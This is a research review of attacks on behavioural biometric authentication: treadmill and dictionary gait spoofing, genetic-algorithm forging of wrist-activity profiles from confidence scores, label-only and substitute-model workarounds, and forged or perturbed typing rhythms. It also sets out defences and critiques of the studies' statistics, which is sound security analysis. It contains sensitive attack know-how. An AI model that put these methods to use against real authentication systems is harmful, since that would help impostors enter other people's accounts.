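Attacks that use recorded walks rely on movements a human body can produce, whereas freely edited features may be physically impossible. Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023), in *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, recorded nine people walking in 178 different ways and tried every recording on the login models of 55 other people. On average, the models accepted 59% of the samples from the most successful recording, compared with 6% of samples from other users' ordinary walks.

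### Earlier attempts to copy a walk

Researchers long considered gait very hard to imitate. Kumar, Isik and Phoha (2020), in *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)*, review the early experiments. Gafurov and colleagues had people imitate one another's gait in 2006 and 2007, and the error rates did not rise. Stang (2007) showed 13 imitators a live plot of their acceleration, and some came fairly close to the target, but the study had only one target. Muaaz and Mayrhofer (2017) used trained mime artists, none of whom matched a victim's gait.

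Bendik Mjaaland's *The Plateau* (2010) suggests a physical reason. Imitators could adopt simple details of another person's gait, but when they changed several things at once, their walk tended to become uneven and mechanical. Most of them got worse with training. Mjaaland and colleagues also found that a walk could look almost the same as the victim's and still produce very different sensor readings.

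The treadmill attack therefore tries to match the sensor readings, not the look of the walk. The attacker steals recordings of the victim's gait, for example with an app that reads the phone's motion sensors. The imitator then walks on a treadmill and gets feedback on five features. If a feature is too low and rises when this imitator walks faster, the imitator is told to speed up. Training ends when more than 70% of the imitator's values for every feature lie within the victim's range. This took fewer than ten rounds for some victims, while for others the imitator still hadn't succeeded after forty.

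In the 2020 study, one imitator attacked 18 people. The false accept rate, averaged over six classifiers and 15 sensor combinations, rose from 4% to 26%.

### A dictionary of walks

Training an imitator for each victim is slow. The 2023 study instead used a collection of recorded walks, which the researchers compare to a dictionary of common passwords. An attacker would find the recording closest to the victim's gait and ask the person recorded to walk that way again.

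The nine imitators differed in height, weight, age and gender. On a treadmill, they varied their speed, step length, step width and thigh lift. Most recorded 21 patterns, which matches nine speeds plus four levels of each of the other three factors, so they seem to have changed one factor at a time. Combining the levels would give 9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 576 patterns. A larger dictionary might contain better matches, unless Mjaaland's limit makes many combinations impossible to walk.

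Different imitators were necessary because the same change in walking affects people differently. When one imitator walked faster, the number of peaks in the sideways acceleration signal tended to rise (correlation 0.70), while for another it tended to fall (−0.75).

The 55 users walked along a corridor with a phone in their right trouser pocket. The phone recorded data from four sensors: an accelerometer, a gyroscope (which measures rotation), a magnetometer and a rotation vector (the phone's orientation). The researchers cut each recording into eight-second samples and computed features such as averages and numbers of peaks. They trained 75 models for each user, one for each pairing of the five classifiers with the 15 possible sensor combinations, using one session for training and another for testing.

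### Results by classifier

The table gives averages over all users and sensor combinations. The false reject rates are approximate because they are calculated from the study's other figures, which are rounded.

| Classifier | False accepts, ordinary walks | False accepts, best recording | False rejects | Half total error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5% | 53% | 13% | 32% |
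| Neural network | 3% | 56% | 19% | 37% |
| Logistic regression | 7% | 62% | 13% | 37% |
| Random forest | 9% | 62% | 19% | 40% |
| Nearest neighbours | 4% | 64% | 8% | 36% |

Kumar and colleagues also write that the attack raised average false accept rates from 6–14% to 32–40%, which seems to contradict the 59%. But those ranges exactly match the five classifiers' half total error rates before and after the attack. This measure is the average of the two kinds of error:

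HTER = (FAR + FRR)/2

The attack raises the false accept rate (FAR) but does not change the false reject rate (FRR), so the half total error rate, the average of the two, rises by half as much as the FAR. The correct figure for false accepts is 59%.

The false reject rates also complicate the ranking. Nearest neighbours accepted the most attack samples but refused the fewest genuine ones, so a stricter setting might have improved its rank. The support vector machine and logistic regression can be compared more fairly, because both refused about 13% of genuine samples. The support vector machine accepted nine percentage points fewer attack samples than logistic regression.

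The rise from 6% to 59% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the first figure is an average over ordinary impostors, whereas the second uses only the most damaging of 178 recordings for each user. Suppose a model accepts every sample from three of the 54 other users and none from the rest. Its average false accept rate is 3/54, or about 6%, but the best impostor succeeds every time. Part of the rise therefore comes from selecting the best attacker, and the study does not report the best ordinary impostor's success rate.

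An attacker would also have to find the right recording. The researchers tried all 178, which a limit on failed logins would prevent. An attacker with stolen recordings of the victim's gait could choose one in advance, but the researchers did not measure how often that choice would be right.

### Results by sensor

Models that used only the magnetometer did worst, and the attack raised their false accepts from 13% to 82%. The accelerometer was the best single sensor, at 5% before the attack and 56% after it. Using all four sensors lowered these figures to 3% and 52%.

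Extra sensors in the same phone therefore helped more against ordinary impostors than against the attack. The same happened in the 2020 treadmill study, where adding the other three sensors to the accelerometer cut false accepts of ordinary impostors from 4% to 2% but left the attack's success rate at 24%. This is probably because all four sensors sit in one pocket and record the same leg, so an imitator who moves that leg correctly can match the expected readings on several of them at once.

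### Does the margin explain the ranking?

Kumar and colleagues consider the support vector machine's lead unsurprising, since its training maximises the margin. They did not test this explanation, for example by training machines with wider and narrower margins. A wide margin keeps the boundary away from the training examples, but those examples did not include the imitators. A wider margin will not exclude an imitated walk that falls well inside the accepted region. The neural network, whose training does not explicitly maximise a margin, came within three points of the support vector machine.

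The lead is also small compared with the effect of the attack. The attack raised the support vector machine's false accept rate by 48 points, and afterwards all five classifiers were within 11 points of one another.

The 2020 results can also be checked against the group's first treadmill study, from 2015, which used the same 18 users and the same imitator but different features. The table compares false accept rates under attack for models that used only the accelerometer.

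| Classifier | Treadmill, 2015 features | Treadmill, 2020 features | Dictionary, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38% | 21% | 47% |
| Neural network | 40% | 22% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 39% | 20% | 62% |
| Random forest | 44% | 24% | 58% |
| Bayes network | 30% | 27% | not tested |
| Nearest neighbours | not tested | 32% | 61% |

The support vector machine came first or second each time, so its good result in 2023 was probably not just luck. But it led the neural network by only one or two points in the treadmill studies, and the Bayes network, which classifies by estimating probabilities, went from clearly the best to second worst when the features changed.

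For the five classifiers tested with both sets of features, the new features lowered the average from 38% to 23%. This 15-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst classifiers with either set. The imitator had trained to match features that the 2015 models used, but the 2020 models used substantially different ones, so keeping the features secret may have helped as much as choosing better ones.

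Nearest neighbours did poorly in both later studies even though it was among the best against ordinary impostors. The way the researchers balanced the training data may be one cause. In the 2023 study, each user had about 22 genuine training samples against 270 from other people, so the researchers added artificial samples between the user's real ones until the numbers were equal. These additions crowd the area around the user's real walks, so an imitated walk that falls nearby may have mostly neighbours labelled "genuine".

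### Differences between users

The attack's success depended far more on the targeted user than on the classifier. With all four sensors, the average false accept rate ranged from 46% for the support vector machine to 55% for the random forest. Averaged over the five classifiers, the rate was at least 96% for 15 of the 55 users and at most 6% for another 15.

The ranking of classifiers also changed from user to user. For one person, the support vector machine accepted 73% of the samples from the best recording, while the forest and nearest neighbours accepted none from any recording. For another, the forest accepted none, while nearest neighbours accepted 90%.

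Kumar and colleagues write that 80% of the accelerometer models and 67% of the four-sensor models accepted at least half of the attack samples. Their user-level results, averaged over the classifiers, are lower, at 31 users (56%) and 29 users (53%). The higher percentages seem to include every user whose false accept rate rose noticeably.

Requiring several accepted samples in a row would help only some users. If each sample had an independent 53% chance of being accepted, five in a row would succeed only 4% of the time, but samples from one walk resemble one another. A longer test does not protect a user whose model accepts every sample from a recording.

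The 2020 study offers an explanation for these differences. For each feature, Kumar and colleagues measured how much the imitator's values overlapped with the victim's, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = Σᵢ √(p₁(i) · p₂(i))

Here p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the shares of the victim's and the imitator's values that fall in interval i. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. For example, if the victim's values are split evenly between intervals 1 and 2, and the imitator's evenly between intervals 2 and 3, only interval 2 contains values from both, so BC = √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

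For three example victims, the median coefficients were 0.63, 0.32 and 0, and the false accept rates were 61%, 29% and 0%. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a designer could use the overlap to find vulnerable users before an attacker does.

It is less clear who makes a good imitator. In the 2020 study, the single imitator did better against people of similar build, but the 2023 study, with nine imitators, found no such advantage.

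### Defences against imitation

Kumar and colleagues suggested two defences in 2023 but tested neither. One was to retrain the classifiers with artificial samples. Mo and Kumar had already done this for gait, but only against random vectors, which are much less like a real walk than an imitator's recording.

The other was to combine devices worn on different parts of the body. Shrestha, Mohamed and Saxena (2016), in *Walk-Unlock*, had tried this with a phone in the pocket, a watch on the wrist and a random forest. One of the researchers studied videos of two victims and then imitated them. The attacker fooled the watch model in 91% of attempts against the first victim and the phone model in 92% of attempts against the second, but never fooled the other model in either case.

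Combining the two devices stopped most attacks on both victims only when the researchers chose the best sensors for each user. With one standard set of sensors for everyone, the attacker succeeded against the first victim 9% of the time and against the second 83% of the time, apparently because the phone's features dominated the decision. Choosing sensors for each user reduced the second victim's rate to zero and left the first's at 9%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 11 or 12 attempts per victim. Shrestha and colleagues also argue that their system resists the treadmill attack, because its features are nearly uncorrelated and one change in gait would not adjust them all, but they did not test this with anyone on a treadmill.

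A stricter test is to teach many people the same walk. In *Continuous Authentication against Collusion Attacks*, Lyu, Cai and Wang (2022) had 20 members of an honour guard practise a prescribed gait for an hour a day over three months. After this training, an older method that compares the shapes of acceleration curves had an equal error rate of 39%, compared with 14.9% on a public dataset of ordinary walks. The people and recordings also differed, so training may not explain the whole increase. The attack also assumes that the account holder cooperates by adopting the easily copied gait.

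Their defence uses changes in the direction of acceleration instead of its strength, and bases each decision on several steps. *Continuous Authentication against Collusion Attacks* reports equal error rates on the trained gait of 7.3% for this defence, 10.9% for a support vector machine and 13.9% for a random forest. When the guards walked in their own style, the rates were 8.0%, 8.9% and 10.0% respectively. Three months of training had therefore made the guards only slightly harder for the support vector machine to tell apart. But the guards had not trained against the new defence, and an imitator with feedback on the direction of acceleration might do better.

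*SyncGait* (2025) describes a login for drone deliveries that checks the recipient's gait with motion sensors and compares the sensor readings with video of the person walking. The comparison stops an attacker who relays the genuine user's signals from elsewhere. It doesn't stop someone who steals the device, because the thief's movements match the readings, so only the gait check protects against theft. That check accepted 0.09% of thieves who walked normally and 0.82% of those who had watched the victim and imitated them. Imitation raised the rate ninefold, but it stayed below 1%. These attackers learned by watching, as in most of the early failed attempts, so the result is weak evidence about imitators who train with sensor feedback.

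Attackers who can inject data do not need to walk. *One Cycle Attack* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses clustering to find gait patterns that fool sensor-based systems. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) uses a generator to create hidden triggers for models that recognise people or activities from motion sensors. A second sensor on the body protects against such attacks only if the attacker can't also inject data for that sensor.

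Mohamed, Salah and colleagues (*GaitSpoofNet*, 2026) trained neural networks to detect disguises in systems that recognise gait from video alone, with up to 98.4% accuracy. No suitable dataset of real attacks was available, so the "attacks" were ordinary recordings of people wearing coats or carrying bags. The networks may therefore have learned to detect coats and bags, which legitimate users also wear and carry.

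## Daily activity profiles of 55 people

A motion sensor on the wrist can record how active someone is over a whole day as well as how they walk. In *A Genetic Attack Against Machine Learning Classifiers to Steal Biometric Actigraphy Profiles*, Garcia-Ceja, Morin and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to recognise 55 people from their daily activity and then forged a profile for nearly all of them. The forest identified a person from among all 55, whereas the gait systems checked a claimed identity. The attacker had no recordings of anyone and relied on the confidence scores the forest returned.

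The data came from research on depression in which each participant wore an activity watch for about 20 days. The researchers averaged the watch's movement counts for each hour and scaled them, so each of the 1,089 days became a list of 24 numbers, mostly between 0 and 1.

A forest of 500 decision trees, trained on half of each person's days, correctly identified the person for 63% of the remaining days. Guessing would be right 1.8% of the time. The task is hard because most people are active by day and asleep at night, so their average days look much alike. A system this inaccurate would work poorly for logging in, so the experiment is more useful as a test of the attack than as a measure of any product's security.

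### Searching with the confidence score

The attacker knows the victim's user ID and the format of a profile, but not what kind of classifier the system uses. For a profile x and a target t, the forest returns a score f(x, t), which is the share of trees that vote for t. The attacker looks for the profile with the highest score:

x\* = arg max over x ∈ [0, 1]²⁴ of f(x, t)

Since a forest has no useful gradient, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It works as follows:

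1. Generate a population of random profiles.
2. Submit each profile and record its score for the target.
3. Choose parents from the population, favouring those with higher scores, and keep the best 5% unchanged.
4. Combine most pairs of parents by exchanging parts of their profiles (crossover).
5. Change a few of the resulting profiles at random (mutation).
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new population. Stop after 1,500 generations, or earlier if the best score has not risen for 100.

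Suppose one random profile gets 12 of the 500 votes because it matches the target's quiet early morning, and another gets 15 because it matches the target's afternoon. A child profile that combines the first's morning with the second's afternoon might get 40. The forest would identify none of the three as the target, but the attacker can already use the scores to choose which profiles to keep.

### Success and cost

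Garcia-Ceja and colleagues counted a forged profile as successful if the forest classified it as the target with a score of at least 0.20, meaning that at least 100 of the 500 trees voted for the target. They ran the attack with three population sizes. The number of queries is approximately the population size times the number of generations.

| Attack | Population | Average generations | Queries per person | People impersonated |
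|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 841 | 8,410 | 76.3% |
| Medium | 20 | 922 | 18,440 | 91.0% |
| Strong | 50 | 1,019 | 50,950 | 94.5% |

The strong attack impersonated 52 of the 55 people, and the weak attack 42. But the weak attack needed only about 11,000 queries per success, compared with about 54,000 for the strong attack.

The strong attack took about two minutes per person when the forest ran on the researchers' own computer. At one query per second, it would take 14 hours. Any ordinary limit on failed logins would stop it, but a service that only analyses activity data might have no such limit.

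Three people withstood all three attacks. The researchers found nothing unusual in their daily patterns and suspected that the search had got stuck on a profile that was better than its near variants but not the best overall. When they doubled the population to 100 and raised the limit to 2,000 generations, the attack succeeded against all three people. These profiles therefore seem to have been harder to forge, but the researchers left open why some users are more vulnerable than others.

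### Why the forest recognised forgeries more often than real days

The forest recognised 63% of genuine days but accepted forged profiles for 94.5% of the people, even though the forgeries also had to reach the 0.20 threshold. This is possible because a person's activity varies from day to day. Someone who sleeps late on a Sunday may produce a profile that looks more like another person's. The genetic algorithm, by contrast, keeps changing the forged profile until as many trees as possible vote for the target.

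The two percentages also measure different things. The 63% is a share of days, while the 94.5% is the share of people for whom at least one of about 51,000 attempts worked. Each person had about ten genuine test days, so if each day had an independent 63% chance of being recognised, practically everyone would have at least one recognised day.

A forged profile may also reveal something about the victim. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues show one that broadly follows the victim's average day but has much higher peaks. From it, they guess that the victim got up around 6 a.m. and went to bed around midnight, but had no record to check this against. Since most of the 55 people have similar days, the forged profile might match many of the others' averages nearly as well. A fairer test would measure whether it is closer to the victim's average than to anyone else's.

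### Transfer to other classifiers

The researchers then submitted the 52 successful forgeries to other classifiers trained on the same data, including naive Bayes and linear discriminant analysis. Naive Bayes estimates how likely each hour's value is for each person and multiplies the 24 estimates. Linear discriminant analysis assumes that everyone's days vary in the same way around a personal average, which leads to flat boundaries between people.

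| Classifier | Accepted with a score of at least 0.20 | Named as the target at any score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 96% | 96% |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 73% | 73% |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 69% | 69% |
| Naive Bayes | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 57.7% | 64% |
| Neural network | 11.5% | 23% |
| Support vector machine | 2% | 33% |

The support vector machine assigned 17 of the forgeries to the right target, but its score was below 0.20 for 16 of them. The first column shows only one success in 52, which makes the model look almost immune.

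The same threshold has a different effect on each family because their scores are distributed differently. A nearest-neighbour score is the share of the k neighbours that belong to the named person. With k = 1 it is always 1, and with k = 5 it is at least 1/5, even if the neighbours belong to five different people, so a threshold of 0.20 can never reject anything. Naive Bayes tends to give extreme scores. If each of 24 hours favours one person over another by a factor of 1.5, the product favours that person by a factor of about 17,000.

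The support vector machine spread its scores much more evenly across the 55 people. A perfectly even spread would give each person 0.018, so a score of 0.10 stands out clearly but is still below the threshold.

Removing the threshold narrows the gap between the support vector machine and the single nearest neighbour from 94 percentage points to 63, so about a third of the gap comes from how the scores are spread. For naive Bayes, the share is about half. The order of the support vector machine and the neural network also reverses, although the difference without a threshold is only five forgeries and could be due to chance. A fair comparison would give each classifier its own threshold, set so that all of them reject the same share of genuine days.

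The study also doesn't report how well these other classifiers recognise genuine days. A classifier that often misidentifies real people will also misidentify many forgeries, which would look like resistance in this table. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues suggest that the single nearest neighbour was the most vulnerable because it recognised new days best, but they infer this from the forgeries themselves and from research on other time series.

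### Why low transfer is not robustness

The attacker optimised every forgery against the forest. An attacker targeting the support vector machine would run the same search on its scores. Low scores would not prevent this, because the genetic algorithm depends only on which of two profiles scores higher.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separate a target's own weakness from its similarity to the attacker's model. Let ℓ be the target's loss, which is high when the target decides wrongly. If the attacker changes the input by a distance ε along the gradient of their own model, the target's loss rises by approximately

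Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

Here ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If ε = 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 4, a direct attack (θ = 0°) raises the loss by 2. Although the target is equally fragile in each case, an attack made on a model whose gradient points 60° away raises the loss by only 1, and at 90° the attack has no effect.

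A forest has no such gradient, so the formula does not apply directly to the activity profiles. A low transfer rate is still ambiguous in the same way, because the support vector machine may be robust or its boundaries may differ from the forest's.

Support vector machines do not appear to be generally immune to direct attacks. On signatures, Hafemann and colleagues' strongest attack defeated RBF machines nearly every time. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results by Agarwal and Ratha on credit card applications, where a black-box attack succeeded 86% of the time against a linear support vector machine and 68% against an RBF machine, but only 32% against a decision tree. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that, under direct attack, related kernel methods were more robust than a neural network on two datasets and less robust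 on a third.

### What helps an attack transfer

Demontis and colleagues found that simple, strongly regularised models are the best substitute models for an attacker to use. Complex models change more when their training data change, so an input that fools one of them may work only because of the particular data it was trained on. They also recommend altering the input until the substitute is as confident as possible in its wrong decision, instead of stopping just past the decision boundary. The genetic algorithm does this by maximising the score, which may have helped its forgeries transfer.

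Most studies of transfer set the attacker an easier task than causing a specific wrong answer. When Papernot and colleagues tested manipulated digits across model families, any wrong digit counted as a success. The decision tree did worst, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the inputs made against other models. A vote among five families still had error rates of up to 44%. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that attacks aimed at a specific wrong answer transfer poorly between families, possibly because gradient methods search only a small region that may not contain the desired answer.

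Each forged activity profile had to pass as one specific person out of 55, so even the 33% success rate against the support vector machine is high, at 18 times the rate of guessing. It probably helped that the genetic algorithm searched the whole space of profiles and that all the classifiers had learned from the same days as the forest. A system trained on other days from the same people would be a harder test of the forgeries.

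Newer results do not give a stable ranking either. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to fool a neural network, then tested them on four classifiers that used handcrafted features based on edge directions. The kernel support vector machine lost the largest share of its accuracy in five of eight setups. In the basic setup, its accuracy fell from 74% to 31%, while that of the linear support vector machine fell from 42% to 27%.

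But Hsain and colleagues attacked the same photographs on which they had trained the classifiers. In cross-validation, which tests a model on photographs left out of training, the kernel machine was right only 33% of the time. Its accuracy under attack was only slightly lower, at 31%, so the attack may mainly have stopped it recognising photographs it had memorised. The linear machine fell further, from 41% in cross-validation to 27% under attack, which is better evidence that the attack worked.

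A single gradient step transferred better than a ten-step attack in all 32 comparisons. The same was true when attackers used a substitute network to get genuine signatures rejected. The ten-step attack probably fits the attacker's own model too closely. Transfer also varies between pairs of models. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports a transfer rate of only 0.6% for one pair among eight models, but no pair had a rate of zero.

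### Hiding the scores

Garcia-Ceja and colleagues also tested a simple defence, in which the forest returns only a yes or no. The strong attack's success rate fell from 94.5% to 1.8%, or one of the 55 people, although it now made 75,000 queries per person. Without scores, a profile with 15 votes looks the same as one with three, so the genetic algorithm can't select the better one.

They describe the 1.8% as equivalent to random guessing because 1/55 is also 1.8%, but that is the chance for a single guess. If the forest assigned random profiles to all 55 people equally often, at least one of the first 50 profiles would match the target 60% of the time. The forest must have assigned nearly all of them to very few people, unless a "yes" also required a score of 0.20. A random profile shows as much activity at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., so it resembles hardly anyone's. In the yes-or-no attack on face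 login, random pictures had also mostly matched a single person.

The defence therefore worked against an attacker who starts with nothing. Dong and colleagues start their own decision-only attack on faces from the victim's photograph because, they explain, random changes to a rejected picture rarely get it accepted, so the attacker gets no guidance. Starting from that photograph, they impersonated chosen people in a gallery of 500. Against ArcFace, the disguised picture differed from the attacker's own by about 16 brightness levels (root mean square) after 1,000 queries and by 2.4 after 10,000.

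That requirement makes the attack largely pointless for activity profiles, because an attacker with a record of one of the victim's real days already has what the genetic algorithm was meant to obtain. The attacker could submit that record unchanged, with an average success rate of 63%.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sample of the target helps an attacker who sees only the label. They started from one picture, moved in a direction suggested by a second, and checked whether the classifier returned the target label anywhere along the way.

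| Number of classes | Second picture from another class | Second picture from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The sample of the target mattered most where there were many classes, although the three rows also differ in dataset. With one such sample and 5,000 queries, the full attack succeeded 81% of the time with 10 classes and 30% with 100, under the same limit on pixel changes. Adversarial training reduced the 10-class success rate from 81% to 5.7%.

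Kazoom and colleagues report much higher success against random forests, between 96% and 100% on five tabular datasets, with an attack they describe as using only labels. However, the attack also ranks features by their influence on the model and, when targeting a specific class, moves the input towards that class's average. Their datasets have at most seven classes, so this is weak evidence about a forest that returns only labels and distinguishes 55 people.

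An attacker can also get around the defence by training a substitute on the system's answers and running the genetic algorithm on the substitute's scores. Papernot and colleagues trained such a substitute with 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Google, which then misclassified 88.94% of their manipulated digits. Decision trees were the hardest to copy. Neural network substitutes agreed with a decision tree on only 49% to 63% of test digits, compared with 77% to 89% for the other types of model. The method also needs a system that returns a name, because a yes or no about one person carries much less information.

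Hiding scores doesn't protect a model once an attacker has a copy of it. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues point out that people who work in AI often share trained models and see this as safe. Anyone who receives the forest can count the trees' votes directly, with no limit on queries.

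## Forged and perturbed typing rhythms

An attacker can forge a typing rhythm with an ordinary program that sends key presses at chosen moments. Typing recognition relies on two basic measurements. Hold time is how long a key stays down, and flight time is the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. If someone presses "a" at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 90 and presses "n" at 150, the hold time is 90 milliseconds and the flight time is 60. Many systems also record the 150 milliseconds between the two presses, which is the sum of the hold and flight times.

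Researchers still use a set of recordings from 2009, in which 51 people typed the password ".tie5Roanl" 400 times each. Each sample includes the Return key and has 11 hold times, 10 flight times and 10 press-to-press times, for a total of 31 numbers.

### An attack on part of a system

In *LSTM-based ensemble models for keystroke dynamics authentication*, Sasikumar and Nagarajan (2026) used these recordings to train a system that identifies which of the 51 people typed a sample. The system multiplies the timings by one another and by themselves to produce 527 features, then keeps the 300 most informative. An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, turns these into 64 numbers. A random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network then classify the 64 numbers, and the system picks the person with the highest average probability. The LSTM receives all 300 features in a single step,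 so it does not process the typing as a sequence.

The system correctly identified 94.75% of unaltered samples. Sasikumar and Nagarajan then computed gradient attacks on the LSTM alone, because tree models can't be differentiated, and ran the altered samples through the whole system. The table shows the system's accuracy when each input could change by at most ε.

| Attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
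|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 88.21% | 87.25% | 84.49% | 73.31% |
| Basic iterative method | 88.24% | 87.21% | 84.41% | 72.57% |
| Projected gradient descent | 88.38% | 87.67% | 86.18% | 78.24% |

The 78.24% more likely reflects a weak test than the robustness that Sasikumar and Nagarajan infer from it. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, so it should normally be at least as effective against the model it attacks as one large step of the same total size.

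This may be partly because other classifiers made the final decision. A single-step attack sometimes carries over to a different model better than a many-step attack does, as Hsain and colleagues found with photographs. But the basic iterative method also takes many steps, and it did more damage than projected gradient descent at every ε. The two methods are very similar, and Yang and colleagues found them about equally effective on faces. A gap of almost six percentage points between them suggests poor settings, such as too few steps, but the paper does not give the number or size of the steps.

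The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed ε, lowered accuracy to 68.98% here, whereas in Hafemann and colleagues' tests on complete signature verifiers it caused every genuine signature to be rejected. Either the attack often failed against the LSTM too, or it fooled the LSTM with changes too small to fool the classifiers behind it. The LSTM's own accuracy under attack would show which, but the paper doesn't report it.

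The losses at small ε also look suspicious. The single-step attack lowers accuracy by 6.5 points at ε = 0.005 but by only one more point at ε = 0.01. Extrapolating to ε = 0 gives an accuracy of about 89%, not 94.75%. The paper's section on attacks refers to a "stacking classifier", in which another model learns to combine the others, whereas the main system averages their probabilities. An LSTM with a stacking classifier scored 89.85% elsewhere in the paper. If that was the system under attack, the attack did not cause about five points of every reported loss.

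### What an attack on the whole system would need

Let t be the raw timings, Φ the calculation of the 300 features and h the LSTM. The final score for person k is

s(k) = [p₁(k | v) + p₂(k | v) + p₃(k | v)] / 3, with v = h(Φ(t))

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities from the forest, the boosted trees and the small network. A full attack would change t and aim at s.

Suppose the LSTM's output layer already misidentifies an altered sample, but the three final classifiers still assign the right person probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The average is 0.53, so the combined result is still correct. An attack on the LSTM may stop at this point because it has succeeded, while an attack on s would continue.

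The two tree models have no gradient, so the attacker would need another method, such as training a smooth substitute that imitates their votes or searching with the confidence scores, as Garcia-Ceja and colleagues did with activity profiles. To impersonate a particular person, the attacker could also move v towards that person's embedding, as in the attacks on face networks. The published test measured dodging rather than impersonation, because it counted any wrong name as a success.

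A program should also be able to type the altered sample. The LSTM receives both a hold time and its square, so if an attack raises a scaled hold time from 1 to 1.05, the square must rise to about 1.10. An attack that changes each input separately could instead lower the square to 0.95. The experiment therefore gave the attacker too much freedom over the inputs, which tends to lower the measured accuracy. It also gave the attacker too little access to the final decision, which tends to raise it, so the 73.31% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on accuracy under a realistic attack.

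Sasikumar and Nagarajan used a mild form of hardening, adding random noise to training samples at 1% of each feature's standard deviation. They did not attack a version trained without the noise, so its effect is unknown.

### Forged rhythms against identity models

An attacker can also forge a typing rhythm without using gradients. Serwadda and Phoha (2013), in *Examining a Large Keystroke Biometrics Dataset for Statistical-Attack Openings*, analysed the typing of more than 3,000 people and used the results to imitate a typical user. Their forgeries raised the mean equal error rates of three password-typing verifiers by between 28.6% and 84.4%, compared with ordinary impostors. These are relative increases, so an equal error rate of 10% would rise to between 12.9% and 18.4%. The survey *Security, Privacy, and Usability in Continuous Authentication* (Baig and Eskeland, 2021) reports what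 is apparently the same result as an increase "from 28% to 84%", which makes the effect sound much larger.

In *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics*, Negi, Sharma and colleagues (2018) compared nine verifiers, assuming an attacker who knows the victim's password but has never seen the victim type it. Besides the 2009 recordings, they used a larger set from nearly 600 people, who typed five common passwords, including "letmein", 100 times each.

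In the stronger of two attacks, the attacker pays other people to type the victim's password. The first guess is the average of their samples. Each later guess is one of the samples x, chosen with probability

P(x) = D(x)² / Σ D(x′)²

where D(x) is the distance from x to the nearest earlier guess. If three samples lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. A failed guess therefore usually leads to a quite different one, which helps if typists fall into a limited number of similar groups.

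The easier attack needs no recordings of the password being typed. The attacker collects hold times for single keys and flight times for pairs of keys from other words. For the password "mustang", for example, the timings for "mu" can come from "mutter" and "mumble". The attacker then generates 20,000 artificial samples of the password and chooses guesses from them in the same way.

The table shows results for six of the verifiers on the larger dataset. The last four columns give the share of users whose accounts the attacker entered.

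| Verifier | Impostors in training | Equal error rate | Stronger attack, 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | Cheaper attack, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the user's average | No | 9.7% | 27% | 52% | 84% | 37% |
| RBF support vector machine | No | 9.7% | 32% | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| Autoencoder | No | 9.9% | 32% | 60% | 88% | 42% |
| Random forest | Yes | 6.7% | 2% | 41% | 78% | 31% |
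| Neural network | Yes | 9.1% | 1% | 49% | 87% | 54% |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 9.0% | 9% | 55% | 94% | 54% |

It is unfair to compare the support vector machine with the forest after one try, when it looks far weaker, because it had trained only on the user's own samples, while the forest had also trained on other people's. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce the user's samples and rejects whatever it reproduces badly. The attacker got past it on the first try 32% of the time, compared with 1% for the neural network that had trained on impostors. The two networks have similar equal error rates, so the gap probably comes mostly from the training data. The attacker's first guess is an average impostor, which the second network had learned to reject.

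The advantage fades as the guesses spread out, and after 50 tries the two networks perform almost equally well. The advantage is also hard to obtain in practice, because a service seldom has recordings of other people typing a given user's password.

The three verifiers trained on impostors can be compared more fairly. Of these, the random forest resisted the attacks best after both 10 and 50 tries. It also did best on the 2009 recordings, where the stronger attack succeeded within 50 tries against 69% of users with the forest, 73% with the neural network and 82% with nearest neighbours. However, the forest's lead over the network there was only two of the 51 people. The attacks also did not use the forest's thresholds, so they do not show how well it would withstand attacks computed to evade it.

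Negi and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the verifiers. One was to normalise each sample by the genuine user's typical values and limit the effect of outliers. On the 2009 recordings, this lowered the equal error rates of the distance rule and the support vector machine from about 15% to 9.1% and 8.7%. They write that it also helped against the attacks, but they give no attack results without it for comparison.

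The other was a stricter threshold, which barely helped. Even when the threshold rejected half of the genuine samples, the stronger attack got past the distance rule within ten tries for nearly half of the users, compared with 52% at the usual threshold.

Later forgeries need fewer attempts. Across typing and four other biometrics, the attack by Habib and colleagues succeeded on the first attempt against 37% of users on average, compared with 19% for the next best method. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (2022) reports that a neural typing recogniser could not distinguish generated samples from those of the person they imitated, but the study tested no other classifier family.

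### Telling people from programs

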